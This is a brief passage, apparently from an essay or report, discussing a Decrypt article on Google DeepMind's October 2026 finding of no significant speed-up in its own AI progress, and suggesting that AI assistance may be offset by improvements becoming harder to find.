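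This may help explain why Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI could still be helping a great deal without raising the overall pace if further improvements were also getting harder to find.
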